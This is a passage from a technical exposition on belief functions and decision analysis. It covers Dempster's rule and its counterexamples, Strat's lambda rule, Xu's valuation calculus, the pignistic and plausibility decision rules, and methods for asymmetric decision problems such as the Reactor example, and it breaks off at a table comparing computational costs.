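The best-known objection to Dempster's rule concerns its final division. Suppose one doctor gives a patient a 0.99 probability of meningitis and 0.01 of a brain tumour, while another gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The only diagnosis they both allow is a tumour, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and divides by 0.0001, so the tumour gets mass 1 although both doctors thought it very unlikely. Lotfi Zadeh used a counterexample of this kind to warn against applying the division blindly.

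Defenders reply that the problem lies in the inputs. The first doctor gave concussion a probability of zero, and the second did the same for meningitis. If both exclusions are correct, a tumour is the only possibility left, however unlikely it seemed. Multiplying and rescaling ordinary probabilities gives the same result.

Doctors make mistakes, and discounting allows for this in belief functions. We multiply each doctor's masses by the probability that the doctor is reliable and add the remaining mass to the whole frame.

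| Reliability of each doctor | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Whole frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 90% | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.010 | 0.053 |

A doubt of 1% about each doctor reduces the tumour's mass from 1 to 0.015. This supports the reply, since the strange result depends on treating the doctors as infallible. But it also shows that a small error in the inputs can change the conclusion completely, so analysts should check the conflict before trusting the masses. Xu and Smets make the conflict visible by skipping the division and leaving the mass on the empty set. Here the empty set would have mass 0.9999, a clear sign that at least one doctor is wrong.

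*A Defect in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2013) argues that the theory cannot consistently treat probabilities as a special case of belief functions and also use Dempster's rule to combine distinct evidence. This objection does not depend on high conflict. For example, suppose two people each toss the same coin many times and find 70% heads, so each gives the next toss a 0.7 probability of heads. Dempster's rule combines these into 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.845, but pooling all their tosses would still give 0.7.

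One answer is that the two results are not distinct evidence about the next toss, because both depend on the same unknown bias. A correct model would include the bias as a variable and combine the evidence about it. This avoids the wrong answer, but it means separate sets of observations are not necessarily distinct in the sense the rule requires.

### Probability intervals as valuations

In *Credal Valuation Networks for Machine Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, Ristic, Benavoli and Arulampalam (2022) represent partial knowledge more simply. Each valuation gives a lower and an upper probability for every configuration, and stands for the credal set of all distributions within these limits. They define combination and marginalisation for the intervals and show that the axioms of a valuation algebra hold. If every interval shrinks to a single number, the operations reduce to those for ordinary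 probabilities.

Intervals need only twice as many numbers as a probability table, so four two-valued variables require 32, compared with up to 65,535 masses. But intervals on single configurations cannot represent everything a mass function can. Suppose we think rain is exactly as likely as not but know nothing about whether the street is wet. The mass function has 0.5 on {(*r*, *s*), (*r*, ¬*s*)} and 0.5 on {(¬*r*, *s*), (¬*r*, ¬*s*)}, which gives each of the four configurations an interval from 0 to 0.5. We would get the same four intervals if we thought a wet street was exactly as likely as not but knew nothing about rain.

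## Choosing acts when beliefs are belief functions

A probability distribution gives each act a single expected utility, but a belief function usually gives it a range, because the configurations in a focal set may have different utilities. To choose an act, we need a rule for handling the range, and some rules are more compatible with fusion than others.

### The hidden sector and the weight λ

*Making Decisions with Belief Functions* (Strat, 2013) uses the example of a carnival wheel with ten equal sectors. Four pay $1, two pay $5, two pay $10 and one pays $20. The tenth is covered and pays one of the same four amounts. The mass function therefore assigns 0.4 to {1}, 0.2 to {5}, 0.2 to {10}, 0.1 to {20} and 0.1 to {1, 5, 10, 20}.

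The visible sectors contribute 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = $5.40. The hidden one adds between $0.10 and $2.00, so a spin is worth between $5.50 and $7.40. We should play if a spin costs $5 and decline if it costs $8, but the range isn't enough to decide whether to play at $6.

Strat (1990), in *Decision Analysis Using Belief Functions*, resolves such cases with one extra number, which we can call λ. It lies between 0 and 1 and mixes the best and worst utility in each focal set:

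value = Σ*ₐ* *m*(*a*) × [λ × (best utility in *a*) + (1 − λ) × (worst utility in *a*)].

A spin is then worth $5.50 + $1.90λ, so paying $6 to play is worthwhile if λ is above about 0.26. Strat interprets λ as the probability that a friend, rather than the carnival operator, chose the hidden amount. If the operator certainly chose it, λ is 0 and a spin is worth $5.50.

The weight also accounts for a pattern of choice that Daniel Ellsberg noticed. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, but on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both preferences, because the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely.

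For a given λ, the bet on red is worth 1/3 of the prize and the bet on black is worth (2/3)λ. The bet on "red or yellow" is worth 1/3 + (2/3)λ, and the bet on "black or yellow" is worth 2/3. Both common preferences follow whenever λ is below 1/2. *Decision making under ambiguity* (Srivastava, 1997) uses Strat's approach to explain the paradox this way.

*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) cites a result of Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz that supports considering only the best and worst utilities under complete ignorance. They required that relabelling acts or states, or deleting a duplicate state, make no difference, that an act that is better in every state never be ranked lower, and that choices from a short list agree with choices from a longer one. Under these requirements and some regularity assumptions, the choice depends only on each act's best and worst outcomes.

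### Xu's calculus

Xu built λ into valuation networks in 1992. A journal version followed, *Valuation-based systems for decision analysis using belief functions* (1997). Xu replaces the probability valuations with belief functions and keeps the other components. The rules for combination are:

- Two belief functions combine by Dempster's rule.
- Two utility valuations combine by addition.
- A belief function and a utility valuation combine by multiplying each focal set's mass by the utility of each configuration in it.

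As with probabilities, mixing addition and multiplication breaks associativity, so Xu specifies that all the utilities are added before they are multiplied by the beliefs. λ gives another reason to add utilities first. Suppose someone holds one $100 bet on black and another on yellow, and λ is 0.3. Valued separately, the bets are worth $20 each, or $40 in total. Together they pay $100 on any ball that isn't red. The probability of drawing such a ball is known to be 2/3, so the pair is worth $66.67.

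The survey *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (March 2026) covers the case λ = 0, where the value is called the Choquet integral. It treats this integral as the natural generalisation of expected value to belief functions. In this case, the value of a sum is never less than the sum of the separate values, and it can be greater, as with the two bets.

After combination, each focal set *a* has a number μ(*y*, *a*) for every configuration *y* in it. To remove a random variable *R*, let *b* be a set of configurations of the other variables and let *c* be a member of *b*. Xu's formula is

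μ(*c*, *b*) = Σ*ₐ* [λ max*ᵧ* μ(*y*, *a*) + (1 − λ) min*ᵧ* μ(*y*, *a*)].

The sum is over the focal sets *a* that project to *b*, and the maximum and minimum are over the configurations *y* in *a* that project to *c*. To remove a decision variable, we use only the maximum.

For example, suppose the intern's tests have shown that 10% of patients have diabetes and 70% do not, but nobody has tested the other 20%. With the utilities used throughout, removing *D* gives:

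| Focal set | Mass | Treat | Do not treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| {*d*} | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| {¬*d*} | 0.7 | 3.5 | 7 |
| {*d*, ¬*d*} | 0.2 | 1 + λ | 2λ |
| Total | 1 | 5.5 + λ | 7 + 2λ |

Not treating is better at any λ. But λ is not a probability of diabetes, because the best case depends on the act. If we treat, the best case is that the patient has the disease, and if we don't, it is that the patient doesn't. So unless λ is 1/2, the two columns divide the untested patients differently. This difference is why λ can explain Ellsberg's pattern, but it also means that Strat's friend would have to know which act we were going to choose.

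If further tests show that the remaining 20% are healthy, every focal set contains one configuration. The best and worst utilities are then equal, so λ cancels and the totals are again 5.5 and 9. λ also cancels with conditional probabilities, since each focal set of the embedded table has only one value of *R* for each condition. Xu's calculus therefore includes the Bayesian one as a special case. When there are no utilities, every configuration in a focal set has the same mass, so λ cancels and the formula becomes ordinary marginalisation of belief functions.

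The calculus also requires Xu's restrictions on conditional tables, described earlier, which make division unnecessary.

### The oil wildcatter

In Xu's example, an oil prospector must decide whether to drill. Drilling costs $70,000. A dry hole pays nothing, a wet one pays $120,000 and a soaking one pays $270,000. The prospector can first buy a test for $10,000. The result is red with probability 0.5, yellow with probability 0.2 and green with probability 0.3. Red means the hole is dry, yellow means it is dry or wet, and green means it is wet or soaking.

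| Result | Worst profit from drilling | Best profit from drilling | Value at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | −$70,000 | −$70,000 | −$70,000 |
| Yellow | −$70,000 | $50,000 | −$10,000 |
| Green | $50,000 | $200,000 | $125,000 |

After a test, the prospector should drill only if the result is green. This plan is worth 0.3 × 125,000 − 10,000 = $27,500. Drilling without a test is worth 0.5 × (−70,000) + 0.2 × (−10,000) + 0.3 × 125,000 = $500, so the test is well worth buying.

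Xu's text mistakenly recommends drilling after a yellow result as well. The tables in Xu's appendix give the −$10,000 above, and drilling after yellow would reduce the plan's value to $25,500.

λ changes the best strategy only after a yellow test result, when drilling is worth −$70,000 + $120,000λ, which is positive if λ is above 7/12. The test is worth buying at any λ. The best plan is worth $5,000 to a complete pessimist and $60,000 to a complete optimist, for whom drilling without a test is worth only $35,000.

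### Why the order of removal matters again

With probabilities, we can remove two random variables in either order, but with λ the order can change the result. For example, suppose *R*₁ and *R*₂ each have two values and we have no information about either. The utility is 10 if *r*₁ and *r*₂ both hold, 0 if *r*₁ holds without *r*₂, and 4 if *r*₁ does not hold. Let λ be 0.7.

- Removing *R*₂ first gives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 at *r*₁ and 4 at ¬*r*₁. Removing *R*₁ then gives 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.1.
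- Removing *R*₁ first gives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 at *r*₂ and 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8 at ¬*r*₂. Removing *R*₂ then gives 0.7 × 8.2 + 0.3 × 2.8 = 6.58.
- Removing both at once gives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

Strat's rule for the pair gives 7 because it applies λ once to the whole focal set. Removing the variables one at a time applies λ twice, as if a friend or an opponent chose the value of each variable separately. The two methods agree at λ = 0 or λ = 1, since two minima or two maxima can be taken in either order.

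Xu avoids the problem by adding a precedence constraint, which requires a decision between every two random variables if the network has any decisions. We then never remove two random variables in a row, and Xu proves that fusion gives the right answer.

This restriction is severe, because a problem with *n* decisions can have at most *n* + 1 random variables. The oil problem satisfies it, as do the ten visits described earlier, in which glucose readings alternate with treatments. The diabetes problem violates it, because the intern sees two symptoms before choosing. The chain from disease to symptom also violates it, because the physician learns neither the disease nor the pathological state before treating. We can merge the variables between two decisions into one, for example by replacing the two symptoms with a single variable that has four values. But merging 30 symptoms would produce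 a variable with over a billion values, and the purpose of fusion is to avoid tables that large.

### Fusing the beliefs first

For a single decision, we can avoid the restriction. Let *u* be the set of random variables that the utility depends on. We fuse the belief functions down to *u*, leaving the utility out, and then apply a decision rule to the small mass function that remains.

Marginalising to *u* does not change the result of Strat's rule. Once we fix the act, the utility of a configuration depends only on its projection to *u*. A focal set therefore has the same utilities before and after projection, including the same best and worst. Belief functions satisfy the three axioms, so fusion gives the correct mass function on *u* however many other variables there are. If the decision maker has observed the value of a variable, we add a mass function with all its mass on that value.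 If the act influences the beliefs, we repeat the calculation for each act.

Suppose the ship's captain is offered a contract worth 10 if the ship is at most one day late and 0 otherwise, while turning it down is worth 5. Fusion has already reduced the model to the arrival delay, with belief 0.266 and plausibility 0.791 that this delay is at most one day. The contract is therefore worth between 2.66 and 7.91, and the captain should accept it if λ is above about 0.45. Several random variables come after this decision, so the problem would violate Xu's condition if we left them all in the network.

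The remaining mass function can still have many focal sets. *Decision-Aware Approximation of Belief Functions for Evidential Combinatorial Optimization* (August 2026) studies how to approximate belief functions for optimisation problems, where the number of possible solutions also makes the last step hard.

### Other decision rules

Smets proposed to keep beliefs as belief functions until a decision is necessary, then convert them into a probability distribution. His pignistic probability, from a Latin word for a bet, divides the mass of each focal set equally among its members:

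BetP(*x*) = Σ *m*(*a*) / |*a*| over all focal sets *a* that contain *x*.

Each amount on the wheel gets 0.025 of the hidden sector's mass, so a spin is worth $6.30. We don't have to choose λ, but the result depends on how we list the possibilities. In one of Denœux's examples, an investor knows nothing about which of three economic scenarios will occur. With equal division, the best stock is worth 41 and the runner-up 40.3. If we split the first scenario according to whether there is life on Mars, the same two stocks are worth 36.25 and 42.5, so the investor changes stocks because of an irrelevant distinction.

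Dividing the mass among outcomes instead of states creates another problem, because it can rank a worse act higher. Suppose we are completely ignorant about four states, in which one act pays 0, 1, 1,000 and 1,000 and another pays 0, 0, 999 and 1,000. The first act pays at least as much in every state. But its possible outcomes, {0, 1, 1,000}, average about 334, while those of the second, {0, 999, 1,000}, average about 666. *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* uses this example against the pignistic rule. Averaging over the four states restores the right ranking, 500.25 to 499.75, but the result then depends again on how we divide the states.

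Cobb and Shenoy proposed the plausibility transformation in 2006. It divides the plausibility of each single value by the total of these plausibilities. On the wheel they are 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, which sum to 1.3, and a spin is worth

(0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 20) / 1.3 = $6.92.

The advantage of this transformation is that it agrees with Dempster's rule. If two independent neighbours, each 60% reliable, report rain, we can combine their reports and then transform the result, or transform each report and multiply the probabilities. Either way, the probability of rain is 1 / 1.16, or about 0.862. With pignistic probabilities the two calculations give 0.92 and about 0.941, so we must combine all the evidence before transforming it.

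We can therefore turn every belief function in a network into a table of plausibilities and run ordinary probability fusion on the tables. But this gives a different answer from fusing the belief functions first, because the transformation does not commute with marginalisation. For example, with one neighbour's report and the earlier rule that rain makes the street wet, fusing the beliefs down to *R* and then transforming gives rain a probability of 1 / 1.4, or about 0.714. Transforming first gives 1.1 / 1.9, or about 0.579, although the rule by itself contains no information about rain. The converted table for the rule sums to 1.1 for rain and 2 for no rain, so it isn't a conditional probability table. If a decision replaced *R*, the acts would have different totals and the problem would no longer be well defined.

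The transformation also does badly on Ellsberg's urn. It gives red a probability of 0.2 and black 0.4, even though exactly a third of the balls are red. The pignistic rule gives each colour 1/3, which preserves the known probability but implies indifference where many people have a clear preference.

Shenoy (2020), in *An expectation operator for belief functions in the Dempster–Shafer theory*, calculates an expectation without first converting to probabilities. Each set *a* of amounts has a value *v*(*a*), the average of its members weighted by their plausibilities. The expectation is

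*E* = Σ*ₐ* (−1)^(|*a*| + 1) × *v*(*a*) × Q(*a*),

where Q is the commonality and the sum covers every non-empty set. The wheel has 15 such sets. The four single amounts contribute 9, and the other eleven reduce this to $6.59. With *n* amounts there are 2ⁿ − 1 sets.

Shenoy concedes that the formula has no intuitive justification and defends it by its properties. It agrees with the ordinary expectation for probabilities, and multiplying every amount by a constant, or adding a constant, does the same to the expectation. Other functions can give impossible results. In one of his examples, *X* is −1, 0 or 1, and the expectation of *X*² calculated from the sets of *X*-values is 1.188, although *X*² can't exceed 1. Translating the beliefs into a mass function on *X*² first gives 0.576. To use the operator in a decision problem, we should therefore fuse the beliefs, translate the result into a mass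 function on utilities, and only then take the expectation.

Denœux and Shenoy instead allow the utility to remain an interval. They adapt von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, using Dempster's rule to reduce a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries. Suppose a ticket pays $100 or nothing, with unknown odds. Someone prefers this ticket to any known chance of 20% or less of winning $100, but prefers any known chance of 30% or more to the ticket. Between 20% and 30%, they can't say which they prefer. In effect, λ is the interval from 0.2 to 0.3, and a spin of the wheel is worth between $5.88 and $6.07.

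One act is preferable to another only if both ends of its interval are at least as high. Someone with this interval can't rank a spin against a certain $6, because $6 lies inside it. *Basic Utility Theory for Belief Functions*, by Zhou, Qin and colleagues, also drops the requirement that people can rank every pair of acts. If the interval shrinks to a point, Denœux and Shenoy's theory gives a single utility for each focal set. Strat's rule is then a special case, so their axioms give it a foundation that Strat did not.

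With four outcomes, the theory may require 24 numerical judgements from the decision maker. Assuming that only the best and worst outcomes of a set matter reduces this to 14, and using the same interval for λ everywhere reduces it to 4.

| Rule | Value of a spin | Use with fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Strat's λ | $5.50 + $1.90λ | During fusion under Xu's condition, or afterwards |
| Pignistic probability | $6.30 | After fusing the beliefs |
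| Plausibility transformation | $6.92 | Before or after, with different answers |
| Shenoy's expectation | $6.59 | After fusing the beliefs |
| Interval utility, λ from 0.2 to 0.3 | $5.88 to $6.07 | After fusing the beliefs, but some acts may stay unranked |

If a spin cost $6.50, the plausibility transformation and Shenoy's expectation would favour playing, while the pignistic rule would favour refusing.

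### Several decisions in sequence

Fusing the beliefs first works for a single decision because we can apply the decision rule last. In a sequence of decisions, we have to evaluate the later decisions before removing the earlier random variables. Averaging in stages gives the same result as averaging all at once when beliefs are probabilities, but not necessarily when they are belief functions.

Denœux and Shenoy describe a two-stage lottery that illustrates the difficulty. An urn holds 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow. If the player draws black or red, the prize is a $100 bet on red from Ellsberg's urn. If the player draws yellow, it is a $100 bet on black from Ellsberg's urn. Combining both stages by Dempster's rule gives mass 3/27 to winning $100, 10/27 to winning nothing and 14/27 to not knowing which.

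If λ is 1/2, evaluating the lottery as a whole gives (3/27 + 7/27) × $100, or about $37.04. Working backwards gives $33.33, because each of the two possible prizes is worth that much. The combined calculation gives a higher value because it applies λ to pairs of possible results. If the bet on red would win and the bet on black would lose, not knowing which bet we hold counts as an even chance of $100.

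Suppose a dealer will buy the player's bet for $35 after the first draw. Before the draw, the player values the bet at $37.04 and plans to refuse. After the draw, whatever colour comes up, the player values it at $33.33 and sells. The player knew in advance that this would happen and learned nothing that could justify the change of plan. This issue is called sequential consistency, a term that *Decision with Dempster-Shafer belief functions* (2012) includes in its subtitle.

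Xu's calculus avoids the reversal by always working backwards. With the dealer's offer between the two draws, it gives the prizes their later values and recommends selling for $35. But the lottery's value can then depend on an option nobody would use. If the dealer offered nothing for the bet, the lottery would be worth $33.33. If we deleted this offer, we would have to merge the draws into one variable to meet Xu's condition, and the lottery's value would rise to $37.04.

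Converting all the beliefs into one joint probability distribution at the start also avoids reversals, since the rest of the problem is then Bayesian, but the answer depends on the conversion and on how we divide up the joint frame. Interval utilities avoid a forced choice, but we may have to keep several unranked acts at each decision, and their combinations can multiply as they did in problems without perfect recall.

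## Problems whose choices and observations vary by scenario

The intern in the diabetes problem always sees the same two symptoms and then chooses between the same two acts. Many problems are less regular. A scenario is a path from the root of a decision tree to a leaf. In a symmetric problem, there are as many scenarios as configurations of the joint frame, and we can draw a tree with the variables in the same order along every path. Any other problem is asymmetric. Demirer and Shenoy distinguish three kinds of asymmetry:

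- Chance asymmetry: the possible values of a random variable depend on the scenario. If a firm decides not to test a product on the market, there are no test results.
- Decision asymmetry: the available acts depend on the scenario. An investor can exercise a share option only after buying it.
- Information asymmetry: what the decision maker knows at a given point depends on the scenario. A physician can check for diabetes with a blood test and a urine test, in either order. The physician knows the blood result when deciding on a second test only if the blood test came first.

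Earlier definitions only compared the number of scenarios with the number of configurations. In *Representing and Solving Asymmetric Bayesian Decision Problems*, a paper from 2000, Nielsen and Jensen (2013) object that this misses problems in which only the order varies. Suppose a mechanic makes two checks in either order and decides between them whether to replace a part. Every scenario includes both checks and the decision, so the two numbers are equal, but the information the mechanic has when deciding depends on which check came first. Demirer and Shenoy compared only the numbers in *Sequential Valuation Networks*, a 2001 conference paper. Their later version adds the condition about order.

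### The Reactor problem

The standard example comes from Zvi Covaliu and Robert Oliver's 1995 paper *Representation and Solution of Decision Problems Using Sequential Decision Diagrams*. Bielza and Shenoy modified the example for their comparison. An electricity company can build an advanced reactor, a conventional reactor or neither. The conventional reactor has an expected profit of $7.76 billion, as calculated earlier. The advanced reactor could earn more but is riskier. The company can first test the advanced reactor's components for $1 billion.

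| Outcome of advanced reactor | Probability | Profit (billions) | Bad result | Good result | Excellent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.660 | 12 | 0 | 0.182 | 0.818 |
| Limited accident | 0.244 | −6 | 0.288 | 0.565 | 0.147 |
| Major accident | 0.096 | −10 | 0.313 | 0.437 | 0.250 |

The last three columns give the probability of each test result for a given outcome. After a bad result, the regulator will not license an advanced reactor.

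Without the test, the advanced reactor is worth 0.66 × 12 − 0.244 × 6 − 0.096 × 10 = 5.496, so the company should build the conventional one. The test gives a bad result with probability 0.1, a good one with probability 0.3 and an excellent one with probability 0.6. An excellent result raises the advanced reactor's chance of success to 90% and its expected profit to 10.043. A good result lowers the chance to 40% and the profit to 0.649. The company should therefore test, build the advanced reactor after an excellent result, and build the conventional one otherwise. This strategy is worth

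0.4 × 7.76 + 0.6 × 10.043 − 1 = 8.13 billion dollars,

compared with 7.76 billion without the test. The test would be worth buying at any price below about 1.37 billion. The licensing rule makes no difference to the solution, because an advanced reactor built after a bad result would lose 7.2 billion on average.

The problem has five variables: *T* (whether to test), *R* (the test result), *B* (what to build), and *A* and *C* (how an advanced or a conventional reactor would perform). Their joint frame has 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 configurations, but there are only 21 scenarios. Six of them have no test: one with no reactor, two with a conventional reactor and three with an advanced one. The same six combinations of reactor and performance can follow either a good or an excellent test result, but only three can follow a bad one.

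All three kinds of asymmetry occur here. A bad result is impossible if the advanced reactor would succeed, the company cannot choose the advanced reactor after a bad result, and it knows *R* when choosing *B* only if it has paid for the test.

### Indicator valuations and effective frames

Shenoy (1995), in *Representing and Solving Asymmetric Decision Problems Using Valuation Networks*, adds indicator valuations, a special kind of probability valuation that assigns 1 to configurations that can occur and 0 to those that can't. In the valuation network, an indicator valuation appears as a triangle with a double border.

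To put the Reactor problem in this form, we first give *R* a fourth value, "no result". We can then use the arrow *R* → *B* in every scenario, since a company that skips the test simply observes "no result". An indicator on {*T*, *R*, *B*} rules out 13 of the 24 configurations:

- Nine combine no test with a bad, good or excellent result.
- Three combine a test with "no result".
- One combines a test, a bad result and an advanced reactor.

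This leaves 11. Another indicator, on {*R*, *A*}, rules out a bad result for a reactor that would succeed.

The effective frame of a set of variables contains the configurations that the indicators allow. To find it, we combine the indicators that involve any variable in the set, then remove the variables outside the set. We combine indicators with a logical "and" and remove variables with a logical "or", as we do with constraints, so we can find effective frames by local computation.

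For example, to remove *A*, we need the effective frame of {*R*, *B*, *A*}. We can find it by removing *T* from its indicator and combining the result with the other indicator on a frame of 36 configurations. Combining both indicators first would require the frame of {*T*, *R*, *B*, *A*}, which has 72. Of the 36 configurations, three pair a bad result with an advanced reactor, and two more pair a bad result with a reactor that would succeed. Excluding these five leaves 31.

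Fusion then works as before, except that every table covers only an effective frame. The indicators equal one on these frames, so we need not multiply by them. Leaving out the forbidden configurations is also safer than multiplying their utilities by zero, because a forbidden act with a utility of zero would look like the best choice if every permitted act had negative utility.

*Valuation network representation and solution of asymmetric decision problems* (2000) describes the method at greater length and uses it to solve Ronald Howard's used car buyer problem.

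### The cost of dummy values

"No result" is a dummy value, included only to make the scenarios uniform. It increases the joint frame from 108 configurations to 144 before the indicators reduce it.

Dummy values can also make the probabilities wrong. Shenoy's 1995 paper uses the oil prospector's problem, but with ordinary probabilities instead of belief functions. If the prospector does not drill, the amount of oil takes the dummy value "unknown". The test result depends on the amount of oil, so the analyst must supply probabilities for the three results given "unknown". Shenoy's table gives each a probability of 1/3.

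The other numbers in the paper imply overall probabilities of 0.41, 0.35 and 0.24 for the three results, from least to most promising. The best strategy is to test and then drill unless the result is the least promising. Under this strategy, the probabilities in Shenoy's model sum to 1/3 + 0.35 + 0.24, or about 0.923, so the model isn't well defined. The joint valuation gives an expected profit of about $23,267 instead of the correct $22,500. Replacing the three entries of 1/3 with 0.41, 0.35 and 0.24 fixes this. The error is easy to miss because the sum is 1 if the prospector always drills after the test or never does.

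Demirer and Shenoy give a general warning that an analyst may have to do a substantial calculation just to fill in the tables when other variables depend on the one with the dummy value.

Information asymmetry is harder still to represent. A precedence constraint applies to the whole problem, but in some scenarios the physician sees the blood result before choosing the second test, and in others afterwards. One solution is to add variables for the first and second results the physician sees. Each would have five values: high or normal glucose in the blood, high or normal glucose in the urine, and no result. A table linking the first of these variables to the choice of test and the two glucose levels would have 3 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 60 entries, all zeros and ones.

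The graph also doesn't show the structure of the problem. The double-bordered triangle in the Reactor network shows that some restriction involves *T*, *R* and *B*, but only its table shows that a bad result rules out the advanced reactor. Even with its tables, a valuation network cannot express that the performance of a conventional reactor matters only if the company builds one. The profit table for that reactor therefore has six entries, four of which are zeros for cases where the company builds something else or nothing.

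### Sequential valuation networks

Demirer and Shenoy's sequential valuation networks, published in a journal in 2006, avoid dummy values. The networks combine valuations with Covaliu and Oliver's sequential decision diagram, a compressed decision tree in which each variable appears only once and labelled arrows show which variable comes next. In the Reactor problem, an arrow labelled "test" leads from *T* to *R*, while one labelled "no test" goes directly to *B*. From *B*, the arrows lead to *A* for an advanced reactor, to *C* for a conventional one, and to the end for neither. The 21 scenarios lie along six paths.

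The order of the variables can differ between paths. In the physician's problem, the arrows form loops because either test can follow the other. The labels and an indicator rule out repeating a test, so no path can go round a loop.

A valuation fragment is a valuation defined for only some configurations of its domain. Every path to *A* goes through "advanced", so the profits of the advanced reactor need only three entries. The profits of the conventional reactor need two, the profit of building nothing needs one, and the test cost needs two. The total is eight entries, compared with 17 in the ordinary valuation network.

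We add two utility fragments by summing their values where both have one, and keeping the existing value where only one does. The product of a probability fragment and a utility fragment is defined only where both have values.

The solution has three stages:

1. Split the problem into sub-problems, one for each path that starts at *T* and stops at some variable.
2. Calculate the probabilities each sub-problem needs, such as those of *A* given *R*.
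3. Starting with the longest paths, fuse each sub-problem with respect to its last variable and pass the result to the sub-problem one step shorter.

The Reactor problem has eight sub-problems:

| Path | Variable removed | Result, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| *T*, *R*, *B*, *A* | *A* | −7.2 after bad, 0.649 after good, 10.043 after excellent |
| *T*, *R*, *B*, *C* | *C* | 7.76 |
| *T*, *B*, *A* | *A* | 5.496 |
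| *T*, *B*, *C* | *C* | 7.76 |
| *T*, *R*, *B* | *B* | 7.76 after bad or good, 10.043 after excellent |
| *T*, *B* | *B* | 7.76 |
| *T*, *R* | *R* | 9.13 |
| *T* | *T* | 8.13 |

By the last step, 9.13 and 7.76 have no variables attached, so we tag them "test" and "no test" to make sure we subtract the cost of 1 only from 9.13. That leaves 8.13 for testing and 7.76 for not testing, so the answer is 8.13.

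Demirer and Shenoy justify the method by comparing it with a decision tree. The method uses the same probabilities and takes the same averages and maxima as the tree, but includes only the necessary variables in each calculation.

They also acknowledge that the method does some unnecessary calculation. It calculates 7.76 for the conventional reactor twice because it doesn't check whether two sub-problems are identical. It also calculates the −7.2 for an advanced reactor after a bad result, although the licensing rule forbids this choice, because we use the rule's indicator only when we remove *B*. Passing the indicators down to the longer paths would prevent this, but would also take some computation. The graph can become complicated, as it does for the physician's two tests. The analyst also has to choose a single order for the variables on each path, even where the precedence constraints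 allow several, and a poor choice can slow the solution.

Demirer and Shenoy conjecture, but do not prove, that their networks can represent every asymmetric problem without dummy values, at least if a decision tree can represent it.

Nielsen and Jensen's asymmetric influence diagrams also split a problem into parts. Labels on the nodes and arrows show when each one applies, and the solution algorithm splits the problem only on variables that affect these labels or restrict later choices. It can then solve each symmetric part as a block with any existing method, whereas a sequential valuation network has a separate sub-problem for each variable on a path.

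### Four techniques compared

In 1999, before sequential valuation networks existed, Bielza and Shenoy solved the Reactor problem with four techniques. One was James Smith, Samuel Holtzman and James Matheson's version of the influence diagram, which replaces each table with a small "distribution tree". For example, the tree for the test result has a single branch for "no test", whatever the reactor's quality.

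| Technique | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Easy to read and solve; no dummy values | Grows exponentially; may need probabilities recalculated first; programs have trouble finding repeated branches |
| Influence diagram with distribution trees | Compact; shows conditional independence; can omit irrelevant variables | Needs conditional probabilities; uses dummy values; repeats restrictions in several trees |
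| Valuation network | Accepts any factors of the joint distribution; records restrictions without repetition; allows more orders of removal | Factors can be hard to interpret; uses dummy values; cannot express some asymmetry |
| Sequential decision diagram | Compact and nearly as readable as a tree; no dummy values; reuses repeated branches | Needs a separate influence diagram and a large table; may need probabilities recalculated; limited forms of utility function |

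Repeating a restriction creates a risk of inconsistency. In the influence diagram, the trees for both *R* and *B* must encode that no test means no result, and an analyst might change one and forget the other. The solution algorithm may also fail to use a restriction in time to avoid a useless calculation. Solving the influence diagram or the sequential valuation network involves calculating the unneeded value −7.2, while the ordinary valuation network's effective frame already excludes that case.

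The sequential decision diagram requires a single utility function, or one made up of functions of one variable each, so Bielza and Shenoy had to merge the test cost and the two reactors' profits into one list with one entry for each of the 21 scenarios.

In Bielza and Shenoy's 1998 supplement, the valuation network requires 116 arithmetic operations, compared with 63 for the decision tree, 69 for the influence diagram and 79 for the sequential decision diagram. Removing *A* accounts for 80 of the 116. The algorithm processes all 31 rows in that step, although 22 have a utility of zero because the company isn't building an advanced reactor.

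Bielza and Shenoy warn against ranking the techniques by these totals. They expect that one could construct a problem to favour any of the four, and the totals omit work such as finding effective frames. Handling asymmetry also takes extra work, which may outweigh the benefit if a large problem has only a few impossible configurations.

They conclude that no technique is best in every respect. They suggest decision trees for small problems, influence diagrams when the probabilities are already conditional, and valuation networks when they are not. Sequential decision diagrams suit problems that need no Bayesian revision of probabilities and have a utility function of the simple form above. At the time, no software existed for the versions of the last three techniques that they compared.

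*Sequential influence diagrams* (Jensen, Nielsen and Shenoy, 2006) presents another alternative, which merges sequential valuation networks with asymmetric influence diagrams and a third language that handles problems where the order of decisions is not fixed.

Thwaites and Smith (2017), in *A New Method for tackling Asymmetric Decision Problems*, consider this the only serious competitor to their own method, the chain event graph. They start from a decision tree and merge points that have the same possible futures with the same probabilities. In the Reactor problem, their method would merge the repeated calculations for the conventional reactor.

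Thwaites and Smith find valuation networks too technical for non-experts. In one of their examples, the valuation network is only slightly smaller than their chain event graph, with 11 nodes and 15 edges compared with 14 nodes and 18 edges, and they consider the valuation network's solution method more complex. However, the chain event graph has to show the possible paths explicitly, so it loses much of its advantage when a problem is nearly symmetric and few of those paths merge.

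## Computational cost, compared with decision trees and influence diagrams

Shenoy (1991) counted 43 arithmetic operations to solve the diabetes problem with valuations, and 71 with either a decision tree or an influence diagram. The medical diagnosis problem, which has a chain from disease to symptom, takes 31 operations with fusion, 49 with an influence diagram and 79 with a decision tree.

| Problem and method | Additions | Multiplications | Divisions | Comparisons | Total |
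|---|---|---|---|---|---|
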